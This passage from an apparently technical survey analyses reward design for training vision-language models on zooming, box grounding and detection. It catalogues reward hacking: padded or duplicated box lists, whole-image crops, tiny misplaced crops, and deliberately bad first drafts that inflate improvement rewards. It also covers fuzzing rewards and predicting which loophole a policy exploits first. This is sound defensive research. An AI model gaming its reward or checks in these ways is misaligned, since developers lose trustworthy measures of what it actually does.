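| IoU | 3.88% | 0.68 | 18.28% |

The last column counts only answers where the model zoomed. A crop is on the evidence if it contains the centre of the annotated region, and the largest crop must not exceed 25% of the image. Some misses could therefore be oversized crops, but the median crop covers 1.00% of the image, so most were probably in the wrong place. Each row is a single run, though a gap of 36 points is unlikely to be chance.

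The state of the overview could reconcile the two studies. Imagine a question about the writing on the cup. A small crop contains the cup 60% of the time and a large one 95% of the time. The model reads the writing correctly in 90% of the small crops that contain it and in 85% of the large ones, which include more clutter. If the crop misses the cup, the model has to rely on the overview, which gives the right answer 25% of the time when blurred and 80% when sharp. These invented numbers lead to the following average rewards:

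| Overview | Small crop | Large crop |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Sharp | 0.86 | 0.85 |

When the overview is blurred, missing the cup greatly lowers the reward, so the reward strongly favours large crops. A miss lowers it only a little when the overview is sharp, and small crops then score higher even if large ones are only slightly less legible.

This explains why the direction can change, but not fully why the crops are tiny. Without any reward for the region, the median crop was 3.50%, so the answer reward made the crops worse, even though correct crops would have raised that model's accuracy by 6.86 points. Perhaps a tiny crop interferes least with an answer the model has already found in the full image, but Dai and colleagues did not test this.

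The studies also differ in their models, their data and the bonus for using the tool. Training Dai and colleagues' model with the answer reward and a blurred overview would show whether resolution is the cause.

### Rewarding overlap and coverage

The IoU reward worked well for Dai and colleagues, and the trained model's crops contributed to its answers. When they replaced the crops with random regions or noise, accuracy on ZoomBench fell by about 8 points, to roughly its level without zooming.

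The reward is the best IoU among the boxes the model requests, minus a penalty for each tool call after the first. Additional boxes within one call carry no penalty, so a policy that is unsure where to look could request several regions at once. The reward also requires an annotated evidence region for every training question.

A tight crop can also score well on plain IoU even if it cuts off the last letters of a sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second training stage, with 256 images on which they drew nested boxes by hand, such as one around the words on a sign and one around the whole sign. The reward is the crop's highest IoU with any of these boxes, but the model receives it only if the crop covers more than 90% of the smallest box. A further term rewards the model for placing the crop's corners close to those of the nearest box.

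For the cup, a crop with a 20-pixel margin on every side earns a reward equal to its IoU, 0.51. A crop the same size as the cup but 20 pixels too far right has a higher IoU, 0.67, but earns nothing from this term because it covers only 80% of the cup. The rule is designed to favour a safety margin. Coverage alone would give the whole image the maximum reward, as with final boxes, but the IoU limits that reward to 0.01 for the cup and 0.16 for the dog.

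The corner term is more lenient. If it averages the four edge errors as shares of the image size, the whole image scores 0.55 for the cup, and a crop with the cup's exact dimensions but shifted 100 pixels to the right scores 0.95 without showing any of the cup. This credit is useful early on, when no crop meets the coverage condition, but it also goes to crops that cannot help with the answer.

After the second stage, the IoU on V\* rose from 25.7% to 37.4% for attributes and from 21.0% to 30.8% for spatial relations, which roughly undid the earlier loss. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.6%, but without the corner term it fell to 76.4%. V\* has only 191 questions, so the difference between 76.4% and 80.6% is eight answers. The second stage also used harder questions, and training on questions from the first stage's sources lowered accuracy slightly, so the new reward may not explain all of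 the improvement.

### Charging for the cropped area

Penalizing crop size requires no annotated regions during reinforcement learning. *Look Where It Matters* (Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty to save computation. Its model, AwaRes, starts with the whole image reduced to half its width and height. It can then request sharp versions of ten fixed regions: the four quarters, the four halves, the centre and the whole image.

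The answer earns up to 10 points for its similarity to the reference. The cost depends on whether an automatic check before training found the overview sufficient:

| Request | Overview sufficient | Overview insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| One quarter of the image | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| The whole image | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The penalty for requesting the whole image is only 0.0075 larger than for requesting a quarter of it, a difference of less than a thousandth of the maximum reward for the answer. Yet removing the penalty for area raised the average number of visual tokens from 36% to 42% of what the full image would need. Removing the entire cropping penalty raised it to 51%.

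GRPO's rescaling may explain why such a small penalty matters, since equally good answers that all include a crop differ in reward only because of crop area.

After learning from examples to request crops, the model requested them too often. Reinforcement learning then reduced the share of questions on which it requested the whole image from 16.6% to 4.9% and raised the share on which it made no request from 46.3% to 72.2%.

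The deduction does not depend on which region the model requests. Shabtay and colleagues chose this so that the model could discover better crops than those in its examples, but it also means that a useless quarter incurs the same deduction as a useful one. If the model can already guess the answer, it can avoid the 2-point penalty by requesting any quarter and ignoring it. A deduction based on area would also slightly favor the tiny, misplaced crops in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

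### Letting a judge inspect the crop

Hou and colleagues reward the content of the crop. Their model, CodeV, writes short programs that crop or otherwise edit the image. A second vision-language model receives the question and the resulting image, but not CodeV's reasoning or code, and judges whether the image helps answer the question. The total reward is the answer reward plus the average of these judgements over all tool calls, which has a lower weight.

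The judge's instructions are that a crop should fail if it is so large or cluttered that the object is hard to see. CodeV also learned from examples with small, well-placed crops before reinforcement learning, so it rarely produced giant crops to begin with.

The next table compares the models on V\* and the 8K version of HR-Bench. A crop counts as relevant if it passes the GPT-4o test described earlier.

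| Model | V\*: correct | V\*: correct with a relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K: correct | HR-Bench 8K: correct with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

On V\*, CodeV is no more accurate than DeepEyes, but about 80% of its correct answers come with a relevant crop. On the harder benchmark, fewer than 20% do. When Hou and colleagues trained the same starting model with an accuracy reward alone, it increasingly answered without using tools.

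The judge accepts a crop that shows any one relevant object. If the question is whether the cup is to the left of the dog, a crop of the dog passes, even though it isn't enough to answer the question. A policy can therefore crop whichever object is easiest to find. Averaging over tool calls strengthens this incentive, because a single crop of an easy object scores 1, while a search that misses first and then finds the cup scores 0.5.

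The GPT-4o test also accepts any one object, and its instructions do not mention oversized crops. Part of CodeV's lead could come from learning to satisfy a criterion that the reward and the test share.

Hou and colleagues therefore also altered the crops at test time, by masking them, replacing them with noise or an unrelated region, or removing them. CodeV changed its later tool calls in 24% to 51% of cases, while DeepEyes almost never did. But CodeV's final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 1% to 6% for the other two models. CodeV reacts to what its crops show, but it can still reach most of its answers without them.

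### An F1 score that tolerates large crops

Dong and colleagues argue that a crop does not need tight edges, because missing the target does far more harm than including some background. Their reward compares the areas of the crop and the annotated box:

modified F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + 0.1 × FP + FN)

TP is the area where the crop and the box overlap, FP is the part of the crop outside the box, and FN is the part of the box outside the crop. The ordinary F1 score would count FP in full.

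For a crop of the whole image, with the dog as the target, TP is 160,000 pixels, FP is 840,000 and FN is 0:

320,000 ÷ (320,000 + 84,000) = 0.79

With the cup as the target, TP is 10,000 and FP is 990,000:

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 99,000) = 0.17

| Crop | IoU | Ordinary F1 | Modified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup, 20-pixel margin on every side | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Left half of the cup | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
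| Whole image, for the dog | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Whole image, for the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

So a model looking for the dog can earn 0.79 without zooming in, more than it would earn for a crop that exactly covers half the dog. The formula still rewards zooming in on small objects, where zooming matters most.

The paper's settings and an illustration suggest that the reward also has a threshold, giving 1 for scores above 0.5 and 0 for lower ones. In that case, any crop that contains the target and is less than 21 times its size would earn 1. The whole image would earn 1 for the dog and 0 for the cup, but a crop of about 458 by 458 pixels containing the cup would earn 1.

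Dong and colleagues compared the 0.1 weight with a weight of 1. Accuracy on VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, rose from 42.9% to 46.3%, and the model used its tools 3.20 times per question instead of 2.13. They do not report whether the crops also grew, so the gain could come from more attempts, larger crops or both.

In this first stage, the model has to find each object mentioned in the original question and report which crop shows it, instead of answering the question. Half of the tool reward depends on the best crop in the attempt, and half depends on the crop that the model names. Failed crops don't lower the best-crop half, and training on that half alone led to many redundant tool calls. Training on the named-crop half alone led to few calls and little exploration.

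A later stage rewards only the format and the correct answer. The model still used its tools about three to five times per question, but the reward no longer ensures that its crops are good.

The same project taught the model to turn rotated documents upright and report which version was correct. When the training set included documents that were already upright, the model learned to always report the original image. Removing these documents raised the score on a test with rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4.

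### Drafts that begin badly

Other models draw a first box, look at it again and then give a final one. A designer who wants useful revisions might reward the improvement:

reward = max(0, final IoU − initial IoU)

A 2026 study of part grounding, the task of locating parts of objects, used this reward. The model learned to make poor first predictions, so their IoU collapsed towards zero.

The formula gives the model an incentive to draft a worse box. Suppose a model drafts the cup's box 20 pixels too far right, with an IoU of 0.67, and then corrects it exactly. It earns 0.33. If it instead drafts a box in an empty corner and then gives the box that is 20 pixels off, it earns 0.67, twice as much, even though both boxes are worse.

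GRPO reinforces the draft along with the final box. Here are four answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Initial IoU | Final IoU | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.21 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.73 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.21 |

Training reinforces answer D most, although it has the worst final box.

If a better draft raises the initial IoU by 0.1, the reward falls unless the final IoU also rises by at least 0.1. The final IoU will usually rise by less, because a model that can redraw the box from the image does not need a good draft.

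Adding the final IoU to a reward for improvement weakens the incentive to produce a poor first draft but does not remove it. If the final IoU and the improvement have equal weight, a better draft raises the reward only if the final box's IoU rises by more than half as much as the draft's.

Another problem is that the lower limit of zero removes any penalty for making the box worse. A random change that raises the IoU by 0.3 half the time and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise doesn't improve the IoU on average. It still earns an average reward of 0.15, while leaving a good draft alone earns nothing.

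### A fixed baseline and credit for the draft

The study's fix is to measure improvement against a fixed outside baseline instead of the model's own draft, and to give credit for the draft as well. The policy cannot lower this baseline by drafting badly. The baseline could be, for example, the IoU of a box that a frozen model drew in advance.

Suppose that the baseline for the four answers above is 0.5 and that the draft earns half its IoU:

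| Answer | Above baseline | Draft credit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | +1.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.83 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −1.39 |

The order is now reversed. The baseline does not contribute to the reversal, because it is the same for all four answers. As long as every final box beats the baseline, the improvement term has the same effect as a plain reward for the final IoU. But if the baseline is 0.9, all four answers fall below it and earn 0 for improvement, so their rewards differ only in the draft credit. Removing the improvement term's lower limit of zero would avoid this.

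The draft credit is necessary for a different reason. Rewarding only the final box creates little incentive for the model to produce a good draft, even though it creates no incentive to spoil one.

Draft credit can also work without an outside baseline if it has at least the same weight as the improvement. With equal weights, the two terms add up to

initial IoU + max(0, final IoU − initial IoU) = the larger of the two IoUs

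A policy then no longer earns extra reward by starting with a bad draft, but it is still not penalized for a revision that makes a good draft worse. With either version, the policy can also give its best box first and repeat it in the revision step. This doesn't make the final box worse, but the revision step then uses computation without improving it.

### Apparent self-correction

An average gain from draft to final box is weak evidence that a model can correct itself. If the IoU rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but the same model reaches 0.8 when it answers directly, revising was no better than answering directly. A fair test compares the final box with a direct answer and also counts how often revision makes a good draft worse.

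*Iterative Visual Thinking* is about apparent self-correction of boxes. Its six-part reward is unstable, and the components could cancel each other out. For example, one component rewards the draft box's IoU, and another rewards the improvement in IoU from the draft to the final box. If the two had equal weights and improvement had no lower limit of zero, they would add up to the final IoU. Four answers with very different drafts but the same final box would then get the same total from these two components, even though each component varied widely.

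Any small remaining term, such as a format bonus, then determines the advantages. Each component's influence therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and tuning the weights cannot fully prevent this because GRPO rescales the rewards after weighting them.

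## Designing a reward that resists exploitation

Most loopholes in detection rewards have a known fix, but a single fix often leaves another loophole open. The reward below combines several fixes for the prompt that names a cup, a dog, a cat, a car and a kite. It extends the formula in *TARS*, which matches boxes by label and divides their total IoU by the larger of the predicted and true box counts.

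### Building the reward

The code first reads the text between the answer tags and ignores everything else. Each entry needs a label from the prompt and four whole numbers that describe a box inside the image, with the left edge left of the right one and the top above the bottom. A single bad entry gives the whole answer a reward of 0, so a list cut off by the length limit also gets 0. Readable answers get no separate credit for their format. Under these strict rules, a policy that rarely writes a readable list gets no signal, so it needs imitation training first.

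An answer should get a reward of 0 only when the policy itself made a mistake. *EviRover* (2026) scores answers with the segmentation model SAM3, which sometimes returns no mask. *EviRover* does not give a reward of 0 in these cases, because that would lower the group's mean reward and shift the advantages of all the other answers. Leaving the affected answer out of the group would also avoid this problem.

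Next, the code checks for duplicates. If a box overlaps an earlier box of the same label with an IoU above 0.5, it still counts as a predicted box but cannot be matched to a true box. Without this rule, a policy that has found five of twenty cups could draw several slightly different boxes around each of the five, and the matching would use the best-fitting one. The code can skip the rule for images where two true boxes of the same category overlap that much.

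The remaining boxes can then be matched one-to-one within each category. In *Vision-R1*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got a COCO mAP of 42.1 when they matched by position alone and 41.9 when they also considered labels, a gap too small to favour either method. Their published reward has no label term, so a perfect dog box labelled "cat" would earn full credit. The choice of matching algorithm matters less. *EviRover* pairs boxes greedily because the best overall pairing would rarely change its reward.

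The reward for each matched pair is its IoU. Dividing the total by the number of predicted boxes would encourage the policy to leave out hard objects, although Visual-RFT++, the 2026 extension of Visual-RFT, keeps that average. Dividing by the larger of the predicted and true counts is better, but as with odLength, a policy that has missed the cup can add a false box for a cat without lowering its reward of 0.50.

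Counting separately for each category closes this gap:

reward = total IoU of the matched pairs ÷ sum over all categories in the prompt of the larger of the predicted and true counts

A category absent from the image has a true count of 0, so every box for it adds 1 to the denominator. The answer that boxes the dog and an imaginary cat now gets a reward of 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33, where the three ones stand for the missed cup, the dog and the cat.

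If the image contains none of the five categories, the formula gives 0 for any box and 0 ÷ 0 for an empty answer, so the code gives an explicit "None" a reward of 1. *VD-DeepStack* (2026), a system for finding defects, instead has its model first state whether there is a defect, and gives a separate reward if this is correct. Clean images then provide a training signal too, but a correct "yes" earns this reward even if the boxes are misplaced or unreadable.

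### Six answers under four rewards

The table uses these conventions:

- All confidences are 1, and boxes for real objects are exact unless they cover the whole image.
- The mAP follows the COCO code for a single image, with ten IoU thresholds and only the categories that have a true object.
- Recall is the share of true objects that have a box with the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5.
- The whole-image answer has one box labelled "cup" and one labelled "dog".
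- The answer with duplicates gives each exact box five times.
- The answer with every category adds one box each for a cat, a car and a kite on the background.

| Answer | mAP | odLength | Recall | Constructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-image boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Every category | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Only the dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
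| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain mAP and recall cannot tell the accurate answer from the padded lists. The constructed reward can, but so can odLength, and the two agree on five of the six answers. They differ more on these:

| Answer | odLength | Constructed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, and a cat that is not there | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dog, and a cup box 20 pixels too far right | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Cup, dog, then a stray cup box | 0.67 | 0.67 |
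| Stray cup box, then cup and dog | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Under the constructed reward, a near miss earns more credit, and a stray box lowers the reward by the same amount wherever it appears in the list. The order matters only if two boxes with the same label have an IoU above 0.5, because the duplicate rule then lets only the first of them match. The constructed reward also gives a weak policy less incentive to guess. Suppose a policy has found only the cup, and the image may also contain a kite. Under odLength, adding an exact kite box raises the average reward if there is any chance the kite exists. Under the constructed reward, the chance must exceed one in three, or one in two if the policy has also found the dog. GRPO's rescaling moves the one-in-three threshold towards one in two, because in a group with only two kinds of answer it removes the size of the difference between their rewards.

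### Where it still fails

As with odLength, some guesses still go unpenalized. A policy that has missed several cups can add one guessed cup box for each missed cup without raising the denominator. This makes the constructed reward hackable for a user who dislikes false alarms, by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses.

The whole-image boxes are a second weakness. Their reward is only 0.09, but if the other seven answers in a group are all "None", GRPO gives the whole-image answer an advantage of +2.65. Squaring the IoU, as *EviRover* does, would lower the reward to 0.01 and leave the advantage unchanged. A minimum IoU of 0.3 would bring the advantage to 0, but would also remove the training signal from poor boxes in the right area.

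No published training run has used this exact formula, so the tables show which answers it scores higher, not what a policy would learn from it. The evidence from training covers only the more general design choices behind the formula.

### Adding terms or multiplying them

Many rewards add several terms, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a reward adds a format score, the ratio of the smaller to the larger box count, and the constructed overlap score. Two boxes on the empty background, labelled "cup" and "dog", earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. An answer with only the exact dog box also earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the code multiplies the three terms instead, the first answer gets 0 and the second gets 0.25.

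Verma found that a text search agent exploited a reward that added several terms together. The remedy was a gate that makes the other terms depend on a correct answer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) applies a similar rule to image descriptions, where a false claim cancels the credit for true claims near it. Replacing this rule with a subtracted penalty, which true claims can outweigh, worsened at least one measured score.

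When a reward multiplies several factors and one of them is 0 in every answer, the product is 0 too, and the policy learns nothing about the other factors. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* compared adding and multiplying rewards for marking fraud in short videos. Adding the IoU and a class score balanced the classes better, but the model stopped improving at locating segments. When the IoU was instead multiplied by (a + b × class score), where a and b are constants, the model learned to locate segments with a mean IoU of 24.8. However, it tended to assign everything to one class, and its recall for the rarest class was 0.07. If a is above zero, a well-placed segment with the wrong class still earns a × IoU, so the class score only partly gates the reward.

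The version that worked best matched each predicted segment to a ground-truth segment and scored the result with a soft F1. This version's training also showed the model rare classes more often, so the reward alone may not explain the improvement.

Averaging two reward terms does not help if both fail to penalize the same errors. *SIFThinker* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages two kinds of IoU to avoid inflated AP rewards. One compares the total area covered by all predicted boxes with the total area of all true boxes. The other is the mean IoU of the matched pairs. In the scene, the exact dog box alone scores 160,000 ÷ 170,000 = 0.94 on the first and 1 on the second, so leaving out the cup lowers the reward by only 3%, and predicting every exact box five times does not lower it at all.

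### Which term dominates a sum

The weights in a sum can also be misleading. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Seg*, derive how much each term contributes to a GRPO update. Leaving out clipping and the penalty for divergence, they find that

influence of a term ∝ its standard deviation × its correlation with the direction of the update

When the IoU of the sampled answers varies by 0.02 and a point score varies by 0.4, the point score has twenty times the influence if their weights and correlations are equal. As the boxes become more consistent, the IoU term loses influence even if its weight stays the same.

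Their remedy replaces each score with its rank among the last 2,048 recorded scores of the same kind, which cover 16 training steps, and then averages the ranks. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* uses a simpler version of the idea, normalizing its box reward separately from the answer and format rewards.

Sun and colleagues compared pass-or-fail, continuous and ranked rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The model draws boxes and points, and SAM 2 turns them into masks. Scores are the masks' mean IoU. ReasonSeg is the hardest of the four tests because its questions describe objects indirectly. In the second half of the table, the model is also instructed to mark what it is looking at as it reasons.

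| Reward | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 79.0 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Continuous | 80.0 | 76.3 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Ranked | 80.1 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 65.5 |
| Pass or fail, with instruction | 79.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Continuous, with instruction | 78.7 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Ranked, with instruction | 80.2 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 |

Ranking is better than plain continuous scores on all four tests with the instruction, but hardly differs from them without it. The paper does not say that the fifth row includes the instruction, but it compares that run directly with the full method. The two continuous runs also use different reward terms, since the first scores edge distances and the second scores the number of boxes. The table is therefore decent evidence for ranking in one set-up, but weak evidence that continuous scores are better than pass-or-fail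 ones.

Ranking also makes the result sensitive to the number of scores in the history. On ReasonSeg, the model reached 63.3 with a history of 128 scores, 66.3 with 512, 67.8 with 2,048 and 65.2 with 8,192. The shortest and longest histories gave worse results than pass-or-fail rewards with the same instruction, which gave 66.1.

### Thresholds that rise during training

A low IoU threshold gives a weak policy something to learn from but does not distinguish good boxes from very good ones. Several projects therefore raise the threshold as training proceeds. In *Vision-R1*, Zhan and colleagues add together three rewards: 1 point for a correct format, the recall, and a precision reward, which is the average IoU of the predicted boxes with poor ones counted as 0. Recall and precision values below a lower cut-off then become 0, and those at or above an upper cut-off become 1.

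| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| IoU needed for a valid box | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lower cut-off | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Upper cut-off | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The schedule was tested on two models with seven billion parameters each. Griffon-G was already good at detection, and Qwen2.5-VL was much weaker. Average recall was calculated with up to 100 boxes per image.

| Model | Second stage begins | COCO mAP | Average recall |
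|---|---|---|---|
| Griffon-G | untrained | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| Griffon-G | after a third of training | 41.5 | 54.6 |
| Griffon-G | halfway | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Griffon-G | never | 39.9 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | untrained | 17.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | halfway | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | never | 26.6 | 36.7 |

The schedule helped the strong model and hurt the weak one. Zhan and colleagues say that Griffon-G produced many low-quality boxes without the second stage, and they present the schedule as protection against reward hacking. However, they do not report the number of boxes, and higher recall with a slightly lower mAP could also be an ordinary trade-off. They conclude that Qwen2.5-VL could not meet the stricter standard. Their main results for that model use the version without a second stage, so the large gains they report did not come from rising thresholds.

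The arithmetic suggests another reason for the lower recall. Suppose that a policy places every box 20 pixels too far right, which gives an IoU of 0.67 for the cup and 0.90 for the dog:

| Answer | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cup | 2.83 | 1.50 |
| Dog only | 2.50 | 2.00 |

In the second stage, the cup box no longer counts towards recall but still lowers the precision reward, so the policy gets a higher reward by leaving the cup out. Both models had lower recall with the second stage than without it, and Qwen2.5-VL's recall ended slightly below its level before training.

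In *One RL to See Them All*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) used far stricter thresholds on the same Qwen model and found that they helped. The reward is the box's IoU if that reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. On COCO images with several objects, the model learned quickly but later declined with a fixed threshold of 0.5, while training with a fixed 0.99 was more stable but slow. With a looser schedule that ended at 0.85, performance levelled off early, and with one that started at 0.9, learning was slow at first. An adaptive schedule that followed the model's success rate had no clear advantage.

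Ma and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.5 to coarse boxes that all earn similar rewards. That explanation would fit a pass-or-fail reward better, because in their formula a better box always earns more once it is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 is extreme for small objects. If the box around a cup is one pixel too far right, it has an IoU of 0.98 and earns nothing, whereas a box around a dog with the same error passes.

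It is unclear why Qwen2.5-VL coped with an IoU threshold of 0.99 in one project but not with 0.75 in the other. One difference is that *Vision-R1* applies two thresholds. A box must reach an IoU of 0.75, and then three quarters of the objects must have such a box before the model receives any reward for recall.

### Few terms or many

Simple rewards are easier to check, and a reward with six parts made training unstable in *Iterative Visual Thinking*. But too few terms can leave part of the output unrewarded. When Sun and colleagues added their terms one at a time, the results were:

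| Accuracy terms | RefCOCO | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 24.1 |
| IoU | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| IoU and number of boxes | 79.8 | 58.3 |
| IoU, number of boxes and points | 80.2 | 67.8 |

Each RefCOCO prompt has one target, so the gain of 6.9 from the second term probably comes from fewer extra boxes. The third term matters because SAM 2 uses the points as well as the boxes, and nothing else in the reward trains the model to place the points well.

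Zhan and colleagues saw a similar effect in *Vision-R1*. Griffon-G's average recall fell from 52.2 to 49.6 when they combined the precision reward with a bonus for the right number of boxes. When they replaced the bonus with a recall reward, average recall rose to 54.2 instead. Verma likewise reports that a search agent trained on a single F1 reward collapsed, while an agent trained on a reward with several terms did not.

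An extra term does not help, however, if it measures what the other terms already ensure. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) compared a simple reward for detecting objects with the panoptic reward of Susano Pinto and colleagues, which also favours accurate masks. Both raised the average F1 from 56.7 to 58.7, and the mean IoU of the masks was 68.0 with the simple reward and 67.7 with the panoptic one. In that model, a well-placed point nearly always leads to a good mask, so rewarding mask accuracy as well added little.

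*From Failure to Feedback* (Liu, Ji and colleagues) shows that a reward with several terms can still leave a large gap. Each matched object can earn 1 point for an IoU above 0.5, 1 for box edges that are off by no more than 10 pixels in total, and 1 for a well-placed point. The code averages these scores over the matched objects only, so the three tests make the boxes more precise but don't penalize the model for leaving out an object.

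### Staying close to the starting model

Most of these projects also subtract a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It discourages learning as well as exploitation, since both change the model's answers.

| Project | β |
|---|---|
| *Vision-R1* | 0.2 |
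| *Artemis* | 0.04 |
| *OPERA* | 0.04 |
| *Dr. Seg* | 0.01 |
| *From Failure to Feedback* | 0.005 |

The weights differ by a factor of 40, and none of these projects reports runs that vary β alone. In theory, long-run training on a plain reward leads to the best policy under the penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β), apart from a common factor. A useless bonus of 0.02 then makes an answer 1.1 times as likely relative to the others at β = 0.2, but 55 times as likely at β = 0.005.

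GRPO weakens the KL penalty's protection because it rescales the rewards first. If the bonus is the only difference within a group, it can turn into advantages of −1 and +1. If that gap of 2 lasted, even β = 0.2 would allow the odds of the answer with the bonus to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This is a rough estimate, since advantages change during training, but it is consistent with the reward hacking that Ni and colleagues describe in their run with an IoU threshold of 0.3, which included a penalty with β = 0.04. In VLM-R1, answers grew longest without the penalty, so it may slow exploitation without preventing it.

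### What the protections cost

A reward that penalizes false boxes can make a policy too cautious. Under the constructed reward, a policy that has found the cup and the dog should report a kite only if it is at least 50% sure. That threshold is too high for a search team looking for a missing person. The designer can soften the penalty by giving each surplus box a weight below 1 in the denominator. At a weight of 0.25, reporting the kite raises the average reward once the policy is 25% sure. GRPO's rescaling partly cancels this adjustment too, so the adjustment works best with GRPO variants that do not divide by the standard deviation.

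*VIEScore2* (2026), which trains a model to mark flaws in images, tested a reward with an adjustable weight for false positives:

true positives ÷ (true positives + α × false positives + (1 − α) × false negatives)

This version had a higher F1 but a lower IoU than the reward the project finally chose, so which one is better depends on the metric. With the chosen reward, three training runs with different seeds all improved both scores. However, false alarms on one set of 115 flawless images rose from 63 before GRPO to 85 after, though flawless COCO photographs produced none either time.

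Stricter penalties make missing annotations more harmful. Like odLength, the constructed reward penalizes correct boxes for objects the annotators overlooked. The designer could exempt categories with incomplete annotations, but the model could then once again add boxes for those categories without penalty.

Every protection also adds settings to choose. The constructed reward needs an overlap limit for duplicates and a value for "None", and perhaps also a weight for surplus boxes and a minimum IoU. *Vision-R1* has three thresholds for each stage and a switching point. The switching point that worked best for one of its two models was the wrong one for the other.

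## Testing a reward before and during training

Scoring a few bad answers by hand takes minutes and can reveal a loophole in the reward, but it cannot show whether a policy will exploit that loophole, because that also depends on what the policy tends to write. Developers therefore need to test the starting model and the training run as well as the reward.

### Attacking the reward

A set of bad answers can work like unit tests for a reward, each checking a comparison that should hold. Comparisons matter more than absolute scores because GRPO uses only differences within a group. Wang and colleagues list two extreme boxes that can inflate hit rates, one shrunk to a single pixel and one covering the whole image. The next table adds tests for the scene with the cup and the dog.

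| Comparison that should hold | A reward that fails |
|---|---|
| The exact cup box beats a one-pixel box inside the cup | Hit reward: both earn 1 |
| The exact cup box beats the whole image | Coverage: both earn 1 |
| Listing each exact box once beats listing it five times | Single-image mAP: both earn 1 |
| Boxing the cup and the dog beats adding a kite that is not there | Single-image mAP: both earn 1 |
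| Boxing the cup and the dog beats boxing only the dog | Average IoU of the predicted boxes: both earn 1 |
| "None" beats any box if the prompt asks only for a kite | The box reward of Deria and colleagues: both earn 0.5 |

Some failures are harmless, such as one-pixel boxes for an agent that only clicks.

Hand-made tests cover only the exploits the designer thought of. A program can look for others by making random changes to correct answers, such as enlarging a box, copying it, relabelling it or reordering the list. It keeps any change that preserves the reward but lowers a second metric, then makes further changes to the altered answer. This search would find, for example, the unpenalized guesses that odLength allows.

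### Which loophole a policy finds first

Searches of this kind, known as fuzzing, examine only the reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined a test of the reward with a test of the starting policy. They trained a text model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. For each kind of worthless answer, they calculated

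exposure = answers per training step × share of the policy's answers of this kind × share of them that the judge accepts

The policy began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That kind was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

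The same calculation for a detection reward might look like this, with invented rates and 256 answers per step:

| Pattern | Share of starting answers | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the whole image | 5% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Every category in the prompt | 2% | 90% | 4.6 |
| Exact boxes, each repeated | 0.5% | 100% | 1.3 |

The policy would probably start by listing every category, even though whole-image boxes are more common and the reward always accepts repeated ones. With a graded reward, an answer could count as accepted if it scores above its group's mean, but Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject.

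The policy also had to learn the worthless answers by imitation first. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Long lists are probably much more common at the start of detection training, because the prompt supplies the categories.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so a successful exploit gets a larger advantage. Tests of a perception reward should therefore include small and crowded objects. Blocking a single exploit is also not enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had prevailed in an earlier run, the policy began to exploit another one only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

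### Blind baselines

Running the starting model without the image shows how much reward it can earn from the text alone. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct this figure for guessing:

blind share = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

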